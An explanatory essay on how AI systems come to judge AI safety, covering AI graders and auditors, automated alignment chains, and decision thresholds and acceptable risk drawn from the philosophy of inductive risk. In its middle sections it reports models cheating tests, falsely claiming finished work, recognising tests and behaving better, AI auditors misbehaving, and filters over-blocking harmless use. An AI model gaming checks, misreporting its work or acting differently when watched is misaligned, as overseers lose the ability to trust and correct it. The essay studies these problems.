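# Risk tolerance and harm trade-offs when AI systems judge AI safety

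## How AI systems come to make safety judgments

A safety judgment is a decision about whether an AI system, or one of its answers or actions, is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make these judgments about both single replies and whole models. A filter passes or blocks a reply, while testers clear a model or send it back, and company leadership then decides whether to release it. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. An AI evaluator is an AI system that tests, grades or studies other AI systems and reports on their safety. How far people can rely on an evaluator depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how safe it, or whoever instructs it, thinks a system needs to be. Further testing does not determine how safe is safe enough.

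AI evaluators are appealing partly because human evaluators are few and short of time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

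### Grading, auditing and deciding on release

Three jobs involve safety judgments, and AI has taken them over to very different degrees. Grading means judging one answer or conversation, auditing means judging how a whole model tends to behave, and release assessment means judging whether a successor model may be used inside or outside the company.

Grading is the most automated way AI systems come to make safety judgments. A model grader is a language model that scores another model's answers, and some graders now score their own output. Since June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models have written a short note after their responses, hidden from the user, on whether the conversation involves potential harm, of what kind and how urgent. The notes mark conversations for later investigation and don't block anything. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations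 that may involve harmful activity*, the notes from one model, Claude Fable 5, picked out 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that is more expensive to run, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because that classifier is also automated, the 78% measures agreement between two automated systems. Self-grading may also be unreliable. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were.

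In a second case, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its filters against biological-weapons content had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Claude Sonnet 5 then reviewed roughly 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. People read the 62, plus a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use. On this account, people read fewer than a hundred exchanges, all of them flagged by Sonnet 5, so they would not have seen any harmful exchange it had missed.

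People and AI systems share the work of auditing a model's alignment, which is roughly whether it does what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) cites auditing tools such as Petri, which measure common failures like deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic has also had Claude train models to reduce such failures. According to Transformer, the company has built agents that design evaluations and run open-ended investigations of new models, though with many limitations. AI auditors also need oversight. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

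People still decide whether to release models, though AI has begun to comment. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, ends with an overall risk assessment and a review of that assessment by Claude Mythos 5. The models assessed included Mythos 5 itself and a somewhat more capable internal model. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 had access to confidential documents, source code and much of the company's internal Slack, and finished the review in 24 minutes. It judged the section an honest and broadly faithful account of what Anthropic believed, but found one passage more reassuring than the facts allowed, because a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), reports a further criticism, that the most informative incident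 was missing, and says Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

Human outsiders who reviewed the same section saw less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic held a veto over publication, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

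### From Agent N to Agent N+1

Some plans for the future give AI a much larger share of the release assessment. The clearest model of such a plan comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, picture AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their final product is an overall safety assessment, which in this model is an estimate of

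P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability, given all the research, that the next agent is not scheming. An agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated: of all the agents that receive a 99%, about 99 in 100 should turn out not to scheme. It can take the form of a structured safety case, a risk report, or simply the judgment of one person or one AI.

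If the assessment is "good enough", the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The chain has to start from an Agent 0 that does not scheme, and the hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the current agent to assess. If Agent N+1 will do safety research, its assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to judge Agent N+2. Small chances of error add up. If each of ten assessments had an independent 1% chance of passing a schemer, the chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

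Early in such a programme, roughly as happens today, people choose the targets, judge what the experiments show and put the assessment together, while agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor outputs. Even at this stage, agents make many small judgment calls. An agent that red-teams a model, for example, chooses which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds. Later, agents invent the metrics and research programmes, and increasingly write the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reading the results of its grants.

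### How errors get through without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues worry that, under this plan, agents with no hidden aims could produce an assessment that looks compelling but is wrong. They set aside the more obvious fear that a scheming agent would sabotage the research. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because everyone would at least know that.

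Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks do not, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. Supervision is harder on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, and safety research has many of these. Researchers cannot test a powerful agent by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the powerful agent from the results. An agent that learns from human approval of such judgments also learns their flaws.

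Human researchers make these mistakes too. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century, until experiments and a better theory displaced it. In safety research, correction may come too late, because people may rely on an overly optimistic assessment and deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend not to notice. Agents will also make some mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will have far more material to check and may be unable to follow some of the arguments.

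The other weak point is adding up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all resting on one unnoticed assumption about how such agents work. In an example with invented numbers, the odds of scheming start even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming would fall below 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a schemer would produce the same favourable results as an honest agent, the probability of scheming is about 9%, even if the papers contain no other mistake.

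Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge models may recognise tests more consistently than anyone realises. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every behavioural test can overstate how well it behaves otherwise, and running more of them helps little. The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for very long-term goals.

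The Institute's paper is an argument about future agents and does not measure how often such errors occur. It does cite the developers' own 2026 reports, which found that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most errors of this sort today, but it is not known how many they would miss on harder tasks.

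Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful about part of the work. His April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical from conceptual alignment research by how people can check it. Empirical work resembles ordinary science. If a researcher induces deception in a model, for example, others can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations. Conceptual work includes identifying threats and devising an overall strategy, and neither experiment nor mathematical proof can settle it at the time someone has to evaluate it. Evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing, where the human record is weaker. Philosophers and political thinkers still disagree over questions that their predecessors argued about, far more than physicists do. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research on Carlsmith's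 definition because physicists could check it against calculation and observation.

Making a safety case is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how the conceptual work is checked. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments but doubt that existing methods are adequate, because they do not yet combine correlated judgments properly. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that succeed on questions with known answers will also succeed on questions without them.

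### What "good enough" leaves open

Even if all these problems were solved and Agent N gave a perfectly calibrated 99% probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, the developers would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of scheming is low enough to deploy it. Two people can accept the same estimate and decide differently without either having misread the evidence.

An AI evaluator judges a system or request unsafe when the probability of danger is above a decision threshold. Setting this threshold is like choosing how much smoke sets off a smoke detector. If the level is too high, the detector may miss a real fire, and if it is too low, burnt toast will cause a false alarm. For AI, a miss means judging a dangerous system or request safe, and a false alarm means judging a safe one dangerous. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but with any given sensor, fewer misses mean more false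 alarms. Risk tolerance is the greatest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the detector misses a real fire. The manager of a nursing home and the tenant of a studio flat can agree on every measurement and still want different settings.

Disputes over real releases are sometimes about the evidence and sometimes about how cautiously to judge it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disputed the evidence, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 in November was partly about caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that one sign of danger the company looks for is a sustained doubling of its pace of development because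 of AI. METR had just estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, with a newer internal model of similar ability. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and the blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, either verdict has a real chance of being wrong, so whoever decides has to prefer one error to the other.

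The phrase "good enough" leaves three such choices unstated. One is what probability of catastrophe to accept. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so it evidently considered a "low" risk acceptable.

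Developers also choose how many wrongful refusals to accept for each harm prevented. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its filters will keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". A filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests would block 10,000 out of every million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attacks the filter prevents, how bad they would have been, and what the blocked users needed.

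The remaining choice is which failures count most. A smoke detector does not respond to carbon monoxide at any sensitivity, so its owner has chosen which danger to detect before adjusting the setting. Anthropic's August report covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice.

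## Why evidence alone does not settle whether a system is safe

Philosophers of science have long debated how to get from an uncertain estimate to a verdict. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence. Carl Hempel introduced the term in the 1960s, but the best-known argument is in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). Rudner observed that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which Rudner regarded as an ethical question.

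Rudner compared two claims from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We demand much more evidence for the claim about the drug because a mistake could kill someone. He also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough. He was not sure they had ever asked themselves the question in this form. A developer that releases a model with some chance of scheming faces a similar question.

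Under this argument, fears and wishes still do not count as evidence. Hempel held that a value judgment can neither support nor undermine a factual claim, and Douglas agrees in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which extends the argument to earlier stages of research. The disaster a scheming model would cause is a reason to want more evidence that a particular model isn't scheming, but it is no reason to think that the model is.

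### The decision threshold

Suppose an evaluator must recommend either releasing a model or withholding it, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If correct verdicts cost nothing, then

expected cost of releasing = p × M

expected cost of withholding = (1 − p) × F

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, describes the usual rule for such choices, the Bayes criterion, which is to take the action with the best expected result. By that rule the developer should withhold the model when

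p × M > (1 − p) × F

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (F + M) > F, so the decision threshold is

F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

Now suppose that two evaluators agree that p is 0.5%. The one who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should release the model, because releasing has an expected harm of 0.495 false alarms and withholding has one of 0.995. The one who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad should withhold it, because the expected harm of releasing rises to 4.995 while that of withholding stays at 0.995. The decision switches from releasing to withholding when a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. More testing might end the disagreement in practice by moving p above 1% or below 0.1%, but no test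 of the model will show how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Correct verdicts often involve some harm or expense too, and leaving this out can distort the threshold. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives an example from screening for lead poisoning, using costs from an earlier medical study. A missed case costs $6,159 and a false alarm costs $168. These figures alone would put the threshold at a 2.7% probability of lead poisoning. But a detected case still costs $4,361, so detecting it saves only $1,798. A correct all-clear costs $63, so a false alarm adds only $105. Using these differences instead raises the threshold to 5.5%. Missing a disease does little additional harm if it has no effective treatment. Likewise, withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if people can already get an equally dangerous one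 elsewhere.

The harm from a false alarm is also easy to understate. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, complains that philosophers writing about inductive risk usually treat overregulation as a cost to industry alone, although unnecessary precautions also use up money that could have improved people's lives. Similarly, when a developer withholds a safe model, people lose the benefits it would have given them.

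The threshold is a probability, but an evaluator's raw evidence is usually a score, and the probability of danger that a score implies depends on how common the danger is. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis tests, for which one estimate treated a miss as 400 times as bad as a false alarm, making the threshold about 0.25%. In the United States, where they put prevalence at 0.05%, a doctor should diagnose the disease only if the result is at least five times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. In Lusaka province in Zambia, prevalence was 0.87%, already above the threshold, so a doctor should diagnose the disease unless the result is strongly reassuring. With the same mediocre test and the same weighting of errors, the best cutoff in the United States catches 14% of cases and raises false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people, while the best cutoff in Lusaka catches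 96% and raises false alarms for 78%.

How to act on a model grader's suspicion score depends on the base rate of the behavior it is meant to detect. A score that justifies blocking a request on a platform full of attackers may not justify blocking it on one where attackers are rare. For scheming, the base rate is a guess, because nobody has a large sample of advanced models whose real objectives are known.

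People can also work backwards from a threshold to the ratio of harms that would justify it. A 1% threshold makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even if whoever chose it never considered that ratio. Kaivanto and Steel apply this reasoning to the 5% significance level that many sciences use by convention. If half the hypotheses under test are true, 5% is the best cutoff for one fairly accurate test only if a false positive is 3.63 times as bad as a false negative. For a much weaker test, the ratio is 1.36. They claim only that these values would justify the convention, not that scientists who use it hold them. An AI evaluator that adopts a standard cutoff from earlier work also adopts an implicit judgment about how bad each kind of error is relative to the other.

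The formula also assumes that the decision-maker wants the lowest expected loss. For cases in which nobody can justify a probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm would withhold the model, even if p were one in a billion. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. Whether to be that pessimistic depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and test results do not settle that either.

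### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead report how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, so that people who have to act can apply their own thresholds. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all gives one of them the wrong answer. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, because people rely on them in countless decisions and a mistake has different consequences in each.

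This reply suits AI safety well. A 0.5% chance of scheming may be tolerable in a model that summarises public documents and has no other access, but intolerable in one that will run a company's safety research. The word "safe" obscures this difference. The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe is already a probability, as Jeffrey would have wanted. An AI evaluator could report 0.5% and let people decide whether that risk is acceptable, so the threshold formula does not prove that the evaluator has to make that decision.

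Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgment. But statements of confidence don't obviously work that way. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is expressing how confident she is, and need not have accepted any further hypothesis about her confidence. MacGillivray adds that uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself. If an evaluator thinks 0.1% and 0.9% are equally likely to be the right figure, its probability is 0.5%. It can separately report how much it expects that number to change with new data, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports its confidence in its findings.

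Steele gives a more practical answer in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. Science advisers often have to report in a format set by someone else, and fitting their beliefs into it can require a value judgment. A model grader that may answer only "pass" or "fail" has to choose which way to err in close cases, as does a risk assessor who must choose between "low" and "very low". This is a good reason to ask evaluators for numbers, but it is not an objection to Jeffrey if they are free to give them.

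### Rat livers and borderline tumours

Douglas found a stronger answer in what scientists do before they have any probability to report. Her main case is research on whether dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants, cause cancer. US regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists have read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and each reading produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading had a new classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

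A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will report few false cancers but miss some real ones, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may allow too much of it. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make the opposite mistakes, at a cost to industry. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its rules. The tumour rate that a regulator sees already depends on how pathologists classified the borderline cases, and the regulator cannot identify those cases from the rate alone.

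Interpreting the tumour counts raised the same problem. The rats on the two higher doses had clearly more tumours than the undosed rats, but those on the lowest dose did not. Some scientists concluded that dioxin, like most poisons, is harmless below a certain dose. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, and that some causes of cancer, such as radiation, have no safe dose. Dioxin seems to make existing cancer cells grow rather than create new ones, so it is not clearly comparable to either most poisons or radiation. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

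Douglas concludes that scientists must weigh the consequences of error throughout their research, at least where they can foresee them. If they refuse, nobody else will do it, because the public never hears about most of the choices they make.

### Keeping the values separate

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science, arguing that scientists can avoid making such choices. As MacGillivray and others report his argument, a scientist who doubts which model or parameter is right can run several and report how far the answer depends on the choice. With enough qualifications, the final claim is so cautious that hardly anyone could doubt it, and the scientist no longer has to make a value judgment about how much certainty is enough. For the rat livers, this would mean publishing two tumour rates, one that counts the borderline growths as cancer and one that doesn't. Betz also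 objects on political grounds to scientists making these choices, because they have no special authority to decide which social harms matter most and do not represent the public.

Building on this idea, MacGillivray proposes that risk assessors should try only to describe the world correctly. A separate decision analysis should then list the available actions, put values on their outcomes and state the rule for choosing between the actions. He accepts that people need values to decide which risks to study and which consequences to count, but he objects to putting values inside the estimate, where no one can see them.

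One of his reasons is that the harm an error does depends on the action taken. Overestimating a flood risk has different consequences if the response is to build a levee, improve evacuation plans or move a whole town. An assessor could not adjust the estimate for each response, and other people might later use it for something else.

Inflating a risk estimate can also count caution twice. Suppose an AI evaluator estimates the risk at 0.5% but reports 1.5% because missing a real danger would be so terrible. A developer that has already accounted for that harm by setting its threshold at 1% will withhold a model that, by its own standard, it should release. If the developer suspects that the evaluator inflated the figure, it may discount the next warning, which could be real. This seems to me a decisive objection to inflating the reported probability.

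Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend science more generally against Douglas. They point out that a significance test helps researchers decide whether an effect in the data is real, but researchers accept a theory only after many different checks. They think bringing in social values would invite wishful thinking and make scientific disagreements harder to resolve, since people have no agreed way to settle disputes about values. This is persuasive for theories that scientists can keep testing for decades. But a developer has to decide about a release much sooner, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat practical decisions as a separate matter.

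### What an AI evaluator decides before it reports a number

An AI evaluator that only reports probabilities still has to choose what to test, how to classify the results, how to combine them and when to stop. Most of the smaller decisions involved are technical, such as how to store transcripts or which formula gives a correct confidence interval. Douglas's discussion of blinding suggests that a choice carries moral weight when competent evaluators could reasonably make it differently and the options predictably lead to more misses or more false alarms. If pathologists do not know which rats received dioxin, a habit of calling borderline growths cancerous should affect dosed and undosed rats about equally, so the two groups can still be compared fairly. Blinding did not work for the slides Douglas discusses, because the livers of rats on the higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

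Evaluators often have to use proxies for a danger they cannot safely produce. Whether a proxy predicts the danger is a factual question, but they may have to choose one before they know the answer. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) compares three tests of whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The simplest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous in the real world, where nobody points to the flaw. A model that succeeds may still be harmless in practice, so treating success as proof of danger would cause false alarms. A harder test could miss a dangerous model, because a capable model may fail for a trivial reason, such as a badly configured tool. An evaluator that has to rely on one of these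 tests must choose which kind of error to risk, although it can reduce the problem by reporting what each result would and would not rule out.

Classifying ambiguous transcripts is the closest parallel to the rat livers. Imagine that an evaluator reads 1,000 conversations and finds 4 clear cases of deception and 12 doubtful ones. The deception rate is 0.4% without the doubtful cases and 1.6% with them. A developer that has promised to retrain any model with a rate above 1% would retrain this one only if the evaluator counted the doubtful cases. Betz's solution works here, since the evaluator can report both rates and let people read the 12 doubtful conversations. It works less well at scale, because people may see only what the evaluator flags, as they did in Claude Sonnet 5's review for Anthropic.

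A preference for one kind of error may be built into the grader during training, before it evaluates anything. Developers can assign a different penalty to each kind of mistake, and training then adjusts the classifier to minimize the total penalty. Two banks with the same customer records will therefore get different credit models if one most fears making bad loans and the other most fears turning away good customers. The right ratio of penalties isn't in the records, so the developer has to choose it. Penalizing both mistakes equally is also a value judgment, and often a poor one when the danger is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, a grader that calls every transcript safe is 99.9% accurate but useless, because it misses every dangerous transcript.

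Developers can avoid part of this by training the grader to give a probability for each transcript, so that users can set their own cutoffs. This applies Jeffrey's division of labour to software. But the probabilities must be accurate near the cutoff, and a grader can hardly learn to distinguish a 0.1% chance of danger from a 1% chance without a great many examples. How often the grader agrees with known answers is a factual question, but whether that is often enough depends on what people will use it for.

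Combining correlated evidence is mostly a technical task, though it can look like a moral one. In the earlier example of ten papers that shared one assumption, a 10% chance that the assumption was false left about a 9% chance of scheming. With a 1% chance that it was false, the chance of scheming would be about 1.1%, and with a 0.1% chance, about 0.2%. A developer with a threshold of 1% would withhold the model in the first two cases and release it in the third, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can measure well. The evaluator should still give its best estimate of that number, and the harm a mistake would cause should not affect the estimate. If the evaluator is unsure, it should show how the chance of scheming changes with the chance that the assumption is false, as MacGillivray recommends. An evaluator that reports only the 0.2% has made a moral choice, because it has hidden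 the possibility of a miss from the people who must decide.

Deciding when to stop testing is the hardest of these choices to separate from values, because there is always a rarer failure that more testing might find. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 50 runs have about a 60% chance of showing nothing wrong. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires 299 runs, or 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1% of runs.

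How much testing is worthwhile depends, like the verdict, on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Of the two evaluators who agree on 0.5%, the one who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad would release the model now, with an expected loss of 0.495 false alarms. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it is worth up to 0.495 false alarms to this evaluator. The other would withhold the model, with an expected loss of 0.995, so the same test is worth about twice as much to them. An evaluator therefore cannot work out when to stop testing from the evidence alone. Someone must give it a deadline or tell it how to weigh the two errors, or it will use its own weighting. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, so whoever set that deadline made the value judgment.

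European law makes this judgment explicit. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and the principle of proportionality limits how much regulators can demand. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, explain how the principle applies to model evaluations. A test must be suitable, meaning that it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It must also be necessary, meaning that no test with a lighter burden would work as well. Its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

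Researchers can do much of the work of comparing tests by measuring what each one costs and reveals. But one test may reveal more about one part of a risk and less about another, and Mougan and colleagues say that when the evidence is incomplete, someone has to make a normative judgment about whether the difference matters. Choosing among the remaining tests requires another normative judgment, because a regulator learns more from a costlier test, and measurements can't determine how much the extra information is worth. The paper suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones, such as BountyBench and CyberGym in the software example, if the early results are worrying or unclear. Evaluators would stop when they had sufficient confidence in their estimate. Deciding what is sufficient again raises Rudner's question of when evidence is "strong enough", although the paper gives considerable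 weight to continuing to test because EU law also contains a precautionary principle.

MacGillivray reasonably suggests that institutions set rules for the choices nobody can avoid. Regulators already tell assessors how to weigh different kinds of evidence and which model to use when the science is unsettled. He accepts that such rules move the value judgment to the institution that writes them, and thinks it belongs there because an institution has more time and authority than a single analyst. A regulator or developer could likewise tell an AI evaluator how to count doubtful transcripts and how many runs to complete, and publish these rules before testing begins. Such rules can cover only the choices that someone has foreseen. Where no rule applies, the evaluator's leaning towards misses or false alarms will affect the result.

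## Deciding what probability of catastrophe is acceptable

The decision threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When a miss could mean human extinction, few people can put a number on that ratio, so it may seem easier to ask directly what probability of catastrophe to accept. People have approached such questions by looking at risks society already runs, setting legal limits, weighing expected benefits against expected harms, and asking what risks anyone may impose on others without their consent. Applied to extinction from AI, these methods give acceptable probabilities ranging from less than one in a billion to 97%.

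The methods differ in their assumptions about whose deaths count, how good a richer or longer life would be, and what would happen if nobody took the risk, but not about how dangerous AI is.

### Risks people already run

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using society's existing behaviour to estimate what risks it accepts. He compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and their estimated benefit in money. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times higher from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

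Starr's method assumes that people understood these risks, had reasonable alternatives, and chose well enough for others to copy them. But a miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) and found that respondents considered the existing risks of many common technologies too high.

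The release of an advanced AI system would be an involuntary risk for nearly everyone, so Starr's results suggest a strict limit. But they cannot show what that limit should be, because no society has a record of knowingly accepting a risk of extinction. The nearest precedent is the first nuclear test, which Rudner used as an example. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the Manhattan Project went ahead with the test. The public knew nothing about it, so the decision does not show what the public would have accepted.

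### Legal limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. Its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional cases. It treats a yearly chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

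The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits by comparison with other dangers. A nuclear plant should increase its neighbours' risks of accidental death and fatal cancer by no more than 0.1% each. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first goal allows an added annual risk of about 1 in 2 million.

Regulators designed these limits for dangers that kill a few people and leave everyone else to learn from the accident. An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would barely meet the British limit for each member of the public, but its expected death toll would be 800,000 a year. The Executive has a stricter standard for large accidents: one that kills 50 people at a single site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident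 that kills 8 billion people should happen no more than once in 800 billion years. This extrapolation is only an illustration, since the Executive never meant its standard for extinction. The resulting limit is 80 million times as strict as the limit for each member of the public, because it depends on how many people would die together instead of each person's own risk.

The middle band may be more useful for AI than either limit, because it requires people to ask what they would have to give up to reduce the risk. If a developer could halve a 1 in 100,000 risk by waiting a month, it would have to wait unless the drawbacks of the delay grossly outweighed the added safety. This would apply even if the risk were already well below the upper limit.

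All these limits also require somebody to estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers do this by breaking an accident into a chain of smaller failures and assigning a probability to each, a method that the US Reactor Safety Study first applied on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method does not transfer easily to AI. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose system used in every kind of setting. A developer that promised to keep the risk below 1 in a million would currently have no accepted way to show that it had done so. Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers in any case, so a risk that nobody can show to be small would count as too high.

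### Expected value

The simplest expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Including the 10¹⁶ people who, on one conservative estimate, might live on Earth in future raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. He takes these figures seriously but does not treat them as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to reason with tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

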